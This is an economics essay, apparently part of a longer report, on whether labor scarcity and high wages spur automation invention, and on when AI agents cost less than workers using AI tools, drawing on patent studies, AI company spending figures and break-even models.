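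The tomato harvester is an example of adoption, since inventors had already built it. San looked for new inventions by searching the text of American patents on harvesting and mowing technology for mentions of 16 crops, and found 2,563 patents between 1948 and 1985 that mentioned at least one. Just before the program ended, foreign workers, nearly all of them Mexican, supplied between 2% of seasonal labor for tobacco and 55% for lettuce. If scarce labor encourages invention, patents should have increased most for the crops that lost the largest share of their workers.

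San found that after the bracero program ended, patents rose by about 3.3% for each additional percentage point of foreign labor that a crop had used. Crops typically differed by 16 percentage points, which corresponds to an increase of about 70%, from four patents per crop each year to nearly seven. Crops that had used few braceros saw almost no change. The increase began right away and peaked after three or four years, so some of the inventions were probably close to ready when the workers left. But patents for the affected crops were still higher more than 15 years later, which suggests most of the inventions were new.

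Growers might have hired braceros mainly for crops that inventors were about to mechanize anyway, so San also estimated the effect using only the differences in foreign labor explained by how far from Mexico each crop was grown and how many people of Mexican origin lived in those areas in 1940. The estimated effect was somewhat larger, at 4.5% per percentage point.

Inventors also seem to have concentrated on the jobs that took the most labor, which fits the theory. Harvesting took about half of the labor that these crops needed, and harvesting patents rose by 3.1% for each percentage point of foreign labor. Cultivating took about a quarter of the labor, and its patents rose by 0.9%. Preparing the soil took less than a sixth, and its patents fell by 0.5%. Neither of the last two effects is statistically distinguishable from zero.

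Inventors responded strongly even though wages had barely moved. A grower who can't find enough pickers at the going wage wants a harvesting machine as much as one who has to pay more for them. San suggests that new inventions helped keep wages from rising. They can't be the whole reason, because new machines take time to reach farms. Existing machines and smaller harvests of some crops probably did more in the first years. A study of farm wages alone would have missed the labor shortage that led to the new patents.

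The inventions did not make up for the lost workers, at least for landowners. In states that had taken part in the program, farmland values fell in counties that had grown more of the affected crops, and they stayed lower for years.

### Immigrants in Germany and aging workers

If a shortage of workers encourages automation, an influx of workers should discourage it. About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to Germany from Eastern Europe between 1990 and 2006, and most took low-skill manual jobs. At first they could choose where to live, and many chose regions with plenty of factory work. From 1996, most West German states began assigning newcomers to regions, using quotas based mainly on population, area and tax revenue. Anyone who moved away within three years lost their welfare benefits. Some regions therefore received more workers than others for reasons that had little to do with local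 employers.

*Labor supply and automation innovation* (Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, 2024) compared European patents by inventors in 127 of these regions. A 10% increase in a region's low-skill workforce reduced automation's share of patents by 3.3 percentage points, which means about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year in an average region. The number of other patents hardly changed. The effect was greatest in the fourth year and then faded, whereas patents for American harvesting machines stayed high for at least 15 years.

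The effect came mostly from large manufacturers and from inventions that improve how a factory operates, rather than machines for sale. These firms were probably inventing for their own factories, unlike the equipment makers that Hémous and colleagues studied. The effect appeared only in regions where employers had been struggling to find workers. The newcomers affected employment more than wages, which fits Germany's strict labor regulations. As on American farms, the supply of workers influenced invention without much change in pay.

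Cheap labor abroad may also make automation less attractive. Bena and Simintzi's *Machines could not compete with Chinese labor* (2019) found that after a 1999 trade agreement, American firms with better access to Chinese workers devoted a smaller share of their inventions to production processes. This is only rough evidence about automation, because process inventions can save materials as well as labor, and many automation inventions, such as new robots, are products for the firms that sell them.

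Population aging creates a labor shortage more slowly, because middle-aged people do much of the manual work in factories and an aging country has fewer of them relative to older people. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) found that countries that aged faster adopted more robots and produced more automation inventions. The response was greater in industries that depend more on middle-aged workers and in those that are easier to automate. An earlier version of the paper reports that in the United States, robots replace workers aged 36 to 55.

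Aging is a useful test because it depends largely on birth rates decades ago, so today's robots can't have caused it. But the evidence on invention compares whole countries, so it is weaker than the evidence from individual firms. For example, a country that ages quickly might also happen to have a strong machinery industry.

Hémous and colleagues used these results to estimate how strongly automation responds to relative wages. The aging study implies an elasticity of 3.9 for adopting robots and 1.5 for inventing automation technology. Lewis (2011) found that American factories adopted less automation where immigration had increased the supply of low-skill workers, which implies an elasticity of 3.6 for adoption. Hémous and colleagues find it reassuring that these figures are similar to their own estimates of 2 to 5, but the conversions rest on many assumptions, and the only figure for invention,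 1.5, is below that range.

### Evidence that points the other way

The United States received millions of immigrants early in the twentieth century, until quotas in the 1920s cut the numbers sharply. In *Immigration and Invention*, Doran and Yoon studied how this episode affected invention. According to a summary by Danzer and colleagues, the study found that low-skill immigration increased the overall rate of innovation. If so, a shortage of workers would have reduced invention.

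This conflicts less with the other studies than it might seem, because Doran and Yoon measured all kinds of invention, while the studies of machinery and German regions found effects mainly on automation. In Acemoglu's theory, an inflow of workers can reduce automation and still increase invention overall. San also points out that immigrants who settle permanently are consumers, citizens and sometimes inventors. Braceros came for a season and went home, so their departure better isolates what happens when employers lose workers.

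The historical evidence is mixed even for invention as a whole. *Mass Migration and Technological Change* (Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz, 2022) found that in nineteenth-century Sweden, places where more people left for the United States produced more inventions. But the study didn't separate automation from other kinds of invention, so it can't show whether the inventors were trying to replace the people who had left.

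Historians also disagree about Robert Allen's high-wage explanation of the spinning jenny. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), collected evidence on the earnings of hand spinners, who were mostly women and children, and concluded that their pay was low. Allen has disputed their interpretation. If Humphries and Schneider are right, high wages for spinners can't explain the spinning machines, and the case doesn't support the simple claim that high wages lead to labor-saving inventions. Labor costs could still have mattered, since hand spinning took an enormous number of hours, and in some theories inventors respond to employers' total spending on labor.

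### Did total research grow?

The modern studies compare firms, crops or regions that a labor shock affected strongly with others that it affected less. This is a good way to test whether the shock changed what people invented, but it can be misleading about the total number of automation inventions. Suppose two machine makers each file 100 automation patents a year. Wages rise for one firm's customers, and that firm hires some of the other's engineers. It then files 110 patents a year, while its rival files 90. The comparison shows a gap of 20 patents, although the total is still 200.

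Some evidence counts against this kind of reshuffling. Patents for crops that had used few braceros did not fall when patents for crops that had used more of them rose, so inventors had not simply moved from tobacco to lettuce. In Germany, the number of non-automation patents stayed about the same while automation patents declined. But engineers could have come from other industries or, in the German case, moved to other regions. The comparisons can also understate the total effect, because if a robot maker learns from a rival's new inventions, both firms invent more and the gap between them shrinks.

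Patents are also an imperfect measure of research. A company might move 50 engineers to an automation project that fails and produces no patent. Another might patent a machine it had nearly finished before wages rose. Hémous and colleagues think the second problem is minor, because firms have a strong incentive to file early and because the effect of wages would otherwise have appeared immediately instead of after two years.

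These studies also don't measure inventions that help workers do their jobs, which is a bigger gap for learning about agents and tools. The "other" machinery patents are mostly for things like saving energy or making equipment more reliable, so their weak response to wages is little evidence of whether wages affect research on tools. San comes closest by comparing different farm tasks, but has to assume that inventions for the tasks that need the most labor are most likely to replace workers.

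*New Frontiers*, by Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, separates patents that automate an occupation's work from patents that augment it. It finds that one invention can do both, replacing workers in some occupations while making workers in others more productive. Combining this classification with the wage data from 41 countries would show whether higher wages shift inventors from augmentation to automation or increase both.

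## Does that evidence apply to AI, which replaces skilled work?

The machinery and farm studies support the idea that inventors respond to the pay or scarcity of workers their machines can replace, and this should carry over to AI. But the workers in those studies did manual jobs, while AI agents write software and legal briefs. AI also differs from factory equipment because one model can serve thousands of occupations and AI companies use it for their own research.

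### When the machine does the skilled work

In the patent study, higher pay for skilled workers reduced automation inventions, because factory machines need skilled people to run them. That reason may not apply to an agent that drafts contracts, since the agent does the skilled work itself. So the finding doesn't necessarily mean that high pay for lawyers and programmers discourages developers from building agents.

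Hémous and colleagues wanted to measure the cost of tasks that machines could take over, but there was no good international data on wages by task, so they used low-skill pay instead. This was a reasonable stand-in because the tasks machines had taken over were mostly done by low-skill workers. It would be a poor measure in the case of AI, which replaces skilled work.

Suppose a robot replaces four factory workers who earn $20 an hour and takes up half the time of a technician who earns $50. It saves $55 an hour, before the cost of the robot. Now suppose an agent that drafts a contract replaces six hours of a junior lawyer's time at $100 an hour and requires an extra hour of checking by a senior lawyer at $300. It saves $300 per contract, before the cost of running it. Raising different people's pay by 10% has these effects:

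| Whose pay rises by 10% | Robot's saving per hour | Agent's saving per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | $55 | $300 |
| The workers it replaces | $63 | $360 |
| The workers it needs | $52.50 | $270 |
| All skilled workers | $52.50 | $330 |

A general rise in skilled pay makes the robot less attractive and the agent more attractive. The agent becomes more attractive only if it saves more in skilled pay than it requires. If the senior lawyer needed two hours to check each contract, the agent would save nothing at any level of pay.

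The pay of junior and senior staff can therefore push in opposite directions within one profession. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what a staff of about 35 did at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He thinks AI could have done 95% of his own work there as a junior staffer, provided that senior economists directed it, but not his later job as chairman, which consisted mostly of meetings, speeches and testimony. This is one person's judgment about an unusual office, but if he is right, high pay for junior economists would encourage research on agents, while high pay for the senior economists who direct the AI would discourage it a little.

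Skilled workers' wages also affect the cost of developing AI. When programmers' pay rises, a coding agent becomes more valuable to customers, but the company developing it also has to pay its own programmers more. A company that makes harvesting machines doesn't have this problem when fruit pickers' wages rise.

The machinery data can't show whether higher wages for skilled workers increase or reduce research into AI that automates their work. Hémous and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that researchers study how far rising high-skill wages explain the emergence of technologies that automate skilled work, such as AI.

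### Which part of AI development could wages affect?

A loom replaces weavers, so a loom maker can consider only weavers' wages. But an AI developer usually starts by training a base model on a very wide range of text and other data, with no particular occupation in mind. It then trains the model to act as an agent by having it practice multi-step tasks, such as fixing software or filling in spreadsheets. Finally, the developer or another company builds an application for a particular job, adding the instructions, data and software connections that the job requires.

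Wages in a single occupation should matter least for the base model. Suppose lawyers earn 3% of all the pay for work that a model could help with. If their pay rises by 10% and nothing else changes, the value of that work rises by only 0.3%. For a company that sells an application to law firms, the value of the work its product could help with rises by the full 10%, so the legal application is much more like the loom than the base model is.

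Agent training falls somewhere in between. A developer has to choose which tasks its model will practice, and it could favor those that take up a lot of highly paid workers' time. But what a model learns from one task often helps with others, and customers also use it for work outside the occupation the developer had in mind. Codex, OpenAI's agent, began as a software development product. OpenAI found that engineering and coding made up over a quarter of the work that employees in business functions did with it. The rest was other kinds of work, so programmers' pay is only a rough guide to what a better Codex would be worth.

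High wages can also justify more customization for a single task, but with diminishing returns. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models how much of a task's labor a system replaces as its developer uses more data, more training steps and a larger model. For a task with two possible answers, a small system replaces 80.4% of the labor and a medium one 91.1%. For a task with 500 possible answers, 10% more training makes the share of labor replaced about 5% larger for a small system, but only about 1% larger for a medium one. A pay rise would then have the most effect on products still at an early stage. These tasks involve sorting items into categories, which is much simpler than what agents do, so the figures illustrate the pattern but don't measure it for agents.

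Base-model research could still respond to the pay of skilled workers as a whole. If all office work became more expensive, a model that can do some of everything would be worth more. This response would be very hard to detect. The patent study worked because some machine makers sold more to Germany than others did, but the few companies that train the best models sell to much the same world market. Better base models also improve tools, so any shift toward agents should show up mainly in agent training and applications.

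### AI companies as their own customers

AI companies employ some of the most expensive workers in the world, and they can use their own agents to do part of those workers' jobs. A company that does this gets the whole benefit of a better research agent without having to persuade anyone to buy it. Labor costs could therefore influence research more directly at AI companies than anywhere else.

Yet AI companies spend far more on computing than on people. Epoch AI, a research group, broke down the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers. Its figures for the Chinese companies come from documents they filed to sell shares, while those for Anthropic rely on press reports and are more speculative.

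| | MiniMax, January–September | Z.ai, January–June | Anthropic, full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | $142 million | $183 million | $4.1 billion |
| Computing to serve customers | $38 million | $9 million | $2.7 billion |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million | $2.9 billion, including all other costs |

Computing has grown very quickly since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

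In the theories where inventors respond to an input's share of total cost, these figures imply that AI companies have more reason to save computing than labor. Cutting MiniMax's research computing by 10% would save about $14 million, while cutting its entire payroll by 10% would save about $5 million. Developers do put a lot of effort into saving computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports one estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year.

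This comparison leaves out the main attraction of research agents, faster research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's stated reasons are progress in AI, help with making AI safe, and cheaper AI for everyone. It describes AI research as largely "a labor-intensive process" but does not mention saving on salaries.

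OpenAI's spending on agents also seems aimed more at getting research done than at cutting payroll. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organization, ranked by agent use, was using over $600 of computing a day on coding agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a user at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Epoch AI found that this use was doubling roughly every month. The staff of leading AI companies also grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

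A company that wants more researchers than it can hire is like the growers who couldn't find enough pickers. It may want agents badly even if salaries are a small part of its budget. But this is a guess about motives. A company racing its rivals would want faster research even if there were plenty of talented researchers.

By mid-August, the agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for each day people worked, up from less than one before June. But they still need a lot of direction. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what they produced, and over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. There are some signs that agents have replaced help from colleagues. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems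 saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

### Can computing power replace researchers?

The effect of researchers' pay on an AI company depends partly on whether the company can make the same progress with fewer researchers and more computing. Researchers and computing could be good substitutes, because extra experiments can make up for less careful thought. They could also be complements, because researchers need a lot of computing to test their ideas.

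Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover 27 combinations of a company and a year. Their basic equation is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r),

where K is computing used for research, H is the number of employees, w is their average pay and r is the price of computing. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing. A value above 1 means that they are substitutes, and a value below 1 means that they are complements.

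Computing became much cheaper relative to labor over the period, and companies used so much more of it that labor's share of costs fell. This gave an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing very good substitutes. If that is right, a 10% rise in pay relative to computing prices leads a company to use about 28% more computing per employee.

The second version of the model gave the opposite answer. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that researchers need to test ideas on AI models nearly as large as the best ones, which keep growing. Each unit of computing became cheaper, but the price of an experiment that size rose faster than wages. Labor's share of costs still fell, so companies had not switched from expensive experiments to relatively cheaper researchers. The estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically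 indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used one-third as much computing for research as for training its models, in every year. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version measures experiments by the ratio of research computing to training computing, so the assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

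Later evidence makes the one-third figure look doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from the MiniMax and Z.ai filings. A different ratio would not change either estimate if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The pay data are also weak, since many figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

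The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu coauthored, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also says the evidence is mixed on whether computing would hold back automated research. There are no public figures on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on running agents.

These estimates matter for agents because agents add to the supply of research labor. If labor and experiments are substitutes, a company can keep gaining from more agents even when it can't get more computing for experiments. If they are complements, the agents soon have to wait for experiments, just as people would, so even if researchers are expensive, the company has little reason to build more agents. Coordination could be another limit. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *The Epoch Brief*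 (2026) that standard models wrongly let a company divide research among any number of "virtual researchers".

Some research tasks may also resist automation for longer than others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does more research with the same computing power from AI that can do tasks only people could do before. The tasks in its model are complements, so abundant AI labor on some can't fully make up for scarce human labor on the rest. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. A company could address such a bottleneck with an agent that takes over the task or a tool that helps researchers do it faster, and high pay makes both more valuable.

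### Direct tests on AI

The closest thing to a direct test measures unfilled jobs instead of wages, and adoption of AI instead of invention. Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026), in *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, used a survey of 2,973 German firms. They counted the vacancies each firm had been unable to fill as planned in 2017, then checked whether the firm had since started using AI. Only 86 firms had, and the share was 4.2% among firms with a shortage and 2.1% among the others.

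In their main analysis, Carioli and colleagues estimated that an average-sized firm with no unfilled jobs had a 2.4% chance of adopting AI, and that five unfilled jobs added 2.2 percentage points. Hiring five people added only 0.2 points, so the result doesn't simply reflect growing firms buying more technology. Innovative firms might be more likely both to adopt AI and to struggle to hire, so the researchers also used differences in shortages that came from the local labor market. A firm can fill its vacancies more easily if other employers in its district have gone bankrupt, and less easily if firms in the same district and industry are also trying to hire. The effect was about twice as large with this method.

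The link was stronger for firms looking for university graduates, and for those looking for people with technical or scientific skills. This is the best available evidence that scarce skilled labor encourages the use of AI, which is the opposite of what the machinery study found for expensive skilled labor. But the shortage may not have caused the adoption. A thriving local industry could have many vacancies and also plenty of money for new technology, and a firm that already planned to use machine learning might have advertised for data scientists before it adopted anything.

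The AI was also different from today's agents. Most of these firms used image recognition or machine learning, and 55% used AI to automate processes. Carioli and colleagues found that shortages in 2017 also predicted AI use in later surveys, up to 2025, but those surveys had no question about whether the AI worked alone or helped an employee. The researchers suggest that firms may be giving complex tasks to less-qualified employees with AI to help them. If so, a shortage of skilled workers would be increasing the demand for tools.

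Evidence on wages themselves comes from a study of robot adoption. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared similar American factories on either side of state borders from 1992 to 2021. A 10% higher minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8% of its average level, which would be a rise from 5% of factories to about 5.4%, for example. This is good evidence that wages affect adoption, but it again concerns low-wage manual work.

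Checking whether firms that pay more use more AI would not show whether high wages lead firms to adopt it. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that European firms that adopt AI pay higher wages, and that adoption raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment. High wages might have led these firms to adopt AI, but AI might also have raised wages by making workers more productive, or well-run firms might both pay more and adopt AI.

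No published study appears to have tested whether higher wages lead to more AI patents or start-ups, or to have measured the effect of labor costs on agents separately from tools. Researchers could start by comparing companies that build applications for one profession, since some sell mainly in countries where that profession's pay has risen quickly and others sell mainly where it has not. They could measure how much of each company's development work goes into systems that finish a task alone.

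## When does an agent cost less than a worker with a tool?

An agent costs less than a worker with a tool when the human time it saves, minus the time people spend directing and checking it, is worth more than the cost of its extra computing and mistakes.

### The break-even wage

Suppose an accountant prepares a small company's tax return. With an AI tool, the job takes h_T hours of her time and c_T dollars of computing. With an agent, it takes h_A hours, which she spends instructing the agent and checking the result, and c_A dollars of computing. At an hourly wage of w, the costs are:

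- Tool: w·h_T + c_T
- Agent: w·h_A + c_A + L

L is the expected loss from the agent's extra errors, meaning the added chance of an error multiplied by the damage it does. The agent is cheaper when

w(h_T − h_A) > (c_A − c_T) + L.

Say the return takes five hours with the tool and one hour with the agent, and that computing costs $2 with the tool and $40 with the agent. The agent is also two percentage points more likely to make an error that brings a $5,000 penalty, so L is $100. The agent saves four hours but adds $138 in other costs, so the break-even wage is $138 ÷ 4, or $34.50 an hour. If the penalty is $20,000, L rises to $400 and the break-even wage to $109.50.

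| Hourly wage | Tool | Agent, $5,000 penalty | Agent, $20,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $152 | $170 | $470 |
| $60 | $302 | $200 | $500 |
| $120 | $602 | $260 | $560 |

With the smaller penalty, the agent saves the firm $102 per return at $60 an hour and $342 at $120. A developer could charge at most that saving on top of the agent's computing costs, so higher wages increase the potential reward for building one. With the larger penalty, a firm that pays $60 an hour wouldn't use the agent even if it were free.

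Banerjee and colleagues count human errors, absences and resignations as costs when they compare employees with agents. If the agent made the $5,000 error one percentage point less often than the accountant, L would be −$50. That saving would exceed the $38 of extra computing, so the agent would be cheaper at any wage.

Firms often have little idea what L is. In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) expect most firms to keep agents in advisory roles until it becomes routine to monitor them, investigate their failures and establish who is liable. A cautious firm might therefore stick with a tool even where an agent would be cheaper on average.

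The formula also leaves out the cost of setting up an agent for each job. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when AI has fixed costs for each task, such as training or fine-tuning a model, its advantage over labor depends on how much of that task a firm does. If preparing the agent for tax returns costs $10,000, a firm that files 100 returns adds $100 to the cost of each, which raises the break-even wage from $34.50 to $59.50. A firm that files 10,000 returns adds only $1 to each, and its break-even wage is $34.75, so two firms that pay the same wages can make opposite choices.

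### Checking is labor too

The accountant's one remaining hour is mostly spent checking, so a firm can save more by checking less. At $60 an hour, cutting that hour to 15 minutes saves $45, which pays off if the risk of a $5,000 error rises by less than 0.9 percentage points (45 ÷ 5,000). At $120 an hour, the same cut saves $90 and pays off if the risk rises by less than 1.8 points. High wages therefore give firms more reason to check less as well as to use more agents, so more errors get through.

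To minimize total cost, a firm should keep checking as long as another minute prevents more expected damage than it costs in wages. Suppose the $5,000 error has a 3.5% chance of occurring without a check, and each half hour of checking halves the remaining risk. The best check then lasts about an hour at a wage of $60 an hour, leaving a 0.9% risk, and about half an hour at $120, leaving a 1.7% risk. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the wage shortens the best check by half an hour and doubles the remaining risk, as long as some checking is still worthwhile.

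This assumes that the damage is a fixed sum, such as a fine or a lost customer, but sometimes the damage is mostly labor. If the accountant has to spend 50 hours sorting out an error, a shorter check that saves 0.75 hours is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of an error by less than 1.5 percentage points. That threshold doesn't depend on her wage, so in this case higher wages give no reason to check less.

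They also matter less for the choice between the agent and the tool. If using the agent raises the risk of 50 hours' extra work by two percentage points, it adds an average of one hour per return, so the agent saves three hours instead of four. Its only other extra cost is $38 of computing, so the break-even wage falls to about $12.70.

Skipping checks also reduces labor costs with tools, as when a worker accepts a chatbot's draft unread. But checking usually makes up a larger share of the human time that an agent requires than of the time a tool requires, so shorter checks favor agents.

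### When the wage stops mattering

If computing were free and errors cost only the time to fix them, the agent would be cheaper whenever it saved human time. The wage wouldn't affect which option was cheaper, so the answer would be the same for a lawyer who earns $300 an hour and a clerk who earns $20.

Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, model the use of AI in roughly this way. A worker has a fixed amount of time, and an hour she spends supervising AI is an hour she can't spend on her own work. Koren and colleagues define an AI system's capability as the amount of work it completes per hour of supervision. She uses the system if

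capability × alignment > value of her own hour.

Alignment measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the system's output matches what the worker's job needs more of. If an hour of her own work produces two units of value and alignment is 0.5, the system has to complete more than four units of work per hour of supervision for supervising it to produce more value than working herself. A system that drafts contracts very quickly may still be no use to a lawyer whose job requires very few new ones.

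In the model by Koren and colleagues, a worker can settle into using AI for part of the day. As the number of finished contracts grows, another one becomes less valuable than the work that AI does badly, so she goes back to doing that work herself. She spends all her time supervising only when AI is more capable. In the basic model by Banerjee and colleagues, by contrast, a firm gives a whole task to whichever worker or agent is cheaper. That may be accurate for a single narrow task, but jobs contain many tasks, so the model by Koren and colleagues is probably closer to how people will use agents.

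Good tools also make agents harder to sell, even when the same developer makes both. Koren and colleagues show that once a worker has adopted one AI system, the next has to meet a standard at least as high, and usually higher, because her time is already more productive. In the tax example, a better tool that cuts the accountant's time from five hours to three would double the agent's break-even wage from $34.50 to $69.

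### One check for several steps

An agent can save checking time by doing several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who has to find data, analyze it and write a report. She could use AI for each step and check each result, or have AI do all three steps and check only the report. Demirer and colleagues call the second arrangement a chain. A chain is essentially a small agent, while AI that a person checks at every step is closer to a tool.

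The drawback is that one failed step ruins the whole chain. If AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, it succeeds at all three with probability q₁q₂q₃, and it has to start again each time it fails. If each check takes t minutes, the expected checking time is t ÷ (q₁q₂q₃). Demirer and colleagues give an example with these figures, which one can read as minutes:

| | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
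|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

When each step is considered separately, the first two are faster by hand and only the third is faster with AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Having AI do all three in a chain takes a person only 15.6 minutes on average. The chain succeeds just 26% of the time and so needs an average of 3.9 attempts, but checking each attempt takes four minutes. AI therefore does the second step as part of the chain, even though it fails at that step 70% of the time and a person would do the step faster on its own.

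This result depends on the check always catching a failure and taking four minutes no matter how many steps came before it. Checking a report is likely to take longer when nobody has looked at the data or the analysis. In this example, the chain would still cost less as long as each check took less than about nine minutes. Checks that miss errors are a much bigger threat to the result, because a wrong report that passes adds no time in the model.

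Chains can also make demand for agents jump. In another example by Demirer and colleagues, a firm uses no AI until the AI's success rate on the easier of two steps passes 50%. From there until about 92%, the firm uses AI for that step alone and checks the result. Above 92%, it is cheaper to have AI do both steps. A small improvement in reliability can therefore lead people to use a product as an agent instead of a tool, even if wages don't change.

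Some evidence suggests that people use AI in this way, though most chains were short. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of the tasks in American occupations with data on what people used Claude for, and asked a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order. The average chain was 1.45 tasks long, longer than chance would produce. Among similar kinds of tasks, a task was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the one just before or after it did. But the Claude data are from 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks.

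An agent may also change whose time a firm has to pay for. In a long-run version of the model, a job's wage reflects all the skills it requires, and steps that AI does unchecked require no skill from the worker. The firm might then hire someone cheaper who only needs to judge the final result, which would lower the wage as well as the hours. But the firm could also need someone more expensive, as with a contract that a junior lawyer could have written but only a senior lawyer can safely approve.

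### When people don't have time to ask

In the model by Ide and Talamàs, human time is the bottleneck. Each task poses a problem, and workers take the ones they can't solve to an expert. AI that can only advise works only when somebody asks it a question, and people ask fewer questions than the available computing could answer, so some of the computing sits idle. Autonomous AI can use it to do other tasks, so it produces more in total.

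In one example, AI can solve 85% of problems, and answering a question takes half as long as doing a task. Each agent needs help with only 15% of its tasks, so one expert can supervise about 13 agents, which is why autonomous AI benefits experts so much.

Beginners earn less when AI can work autonomously than when it can only advise. In this example, where a completed task is worth 1, someone who can solve no problems alone earns 0.85 with AI that only advises and 0.425 with autonomous AI. The advice is equally good in both cases, but with autonomous AI her employer has to pay for computing that could otherwise do tasks by itself. She may still be better off than without any AI if the AI is knowledgeable enough. People who know exactly as much as an autonomous AI always lose, because they compete with it directly.

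An agent in this model always recognizes a problem it can't solve, so nobody has to check its finished work. Real agents sometimes give wrong answers without warning. If the expert also had to check every task, and each check took a tenth as long as the task, she could supervise fewer than six agents instead of 13. Autonomous AI could still produce more than AI that only advises, but much of the advantage for experts would disappear.

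In the model, computing is plentiful compared with human time, but it isn't cheap. Renting the computing for one agent costs as much as the value of what the agent could produce alone, which is also what a person with the same knowledge earns. A company that spends about as much on computing as on payroll may therefore be using agents sensibly.

### What computing costs now

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from AI has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, quotes one of the report's examples. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, another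 OpenAI model did about as well for $0.0004 a question.

Cheaper hardware explains only part of the fall in AI costs. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the cost of computing. The pace varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one math benchmark but only about threefold on a harder one.

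If the accountant's $38 of extra computing fell by a factor of 13, to about $3, the break-even wage would fall from $34.50 to $25.70. Free computing would lower it only to $25, because the agent's errors would still cost $100 per return. With the $20,000 penalty, the break-even wage could not fall below $100. For work like this, further price cuts soon have little effect on the break-even wage, and a developer that wants to sell more agents has to make them more reliable.

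The Epoch AI report doesn't measure average prices, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). Buyers get the full saving only if they keep asking for the same performance, and many companies have instead moved to better models and to agents, which use far more computing per task. Huxiu's *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that one interaction with a well-designed agent system costs about $1.20, while a simple AI workflow cost $0.04 in 2023. It also reports that companies' total AI bills rose by about 320% while the price of GPT-4-level performance fell by 98%. These figures are rough, but they fit with other reports. Daly (2026), in *Why AI Spending Is Soaring*, attributes higher bills to a switch from fixed licenses to usage-based charges.

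Demirer and colleagues assume that another AI attempt costs the firm nothing. That is reasonable under a flat subscription, but when a firm pays by use, every failed attempt adds to the bill.

Most companies still spend almost nothing on AI compared with wages. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) reports data from Ramp, which sells expense-management software. The median American firm in Ramp's sample spent $11.38 per employee a month on AI. The top 1% spent $7,500, or about $90,000 a year. *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (Tunguz, 2026) calculates that spending at this level is 40% of the $224,000 a year that a senior software engineer costs.

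At a few AI companies, computing costs as much as people or more. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an Nvidia vice president as saying that computing costs "far" more than the employees on his team. Uber's engineers reportedly used up the company's 2026 AI budget within a few months. Anthropic disclosed in its filing to sell shares that its own use of Claude in April 2026, valued at the prices customers pay, exceeded its monthly personnel costs excluding stock, according to Neely (2026) in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*. Anthropic doesn't pay those prices, so its actual cost was presumably lower.

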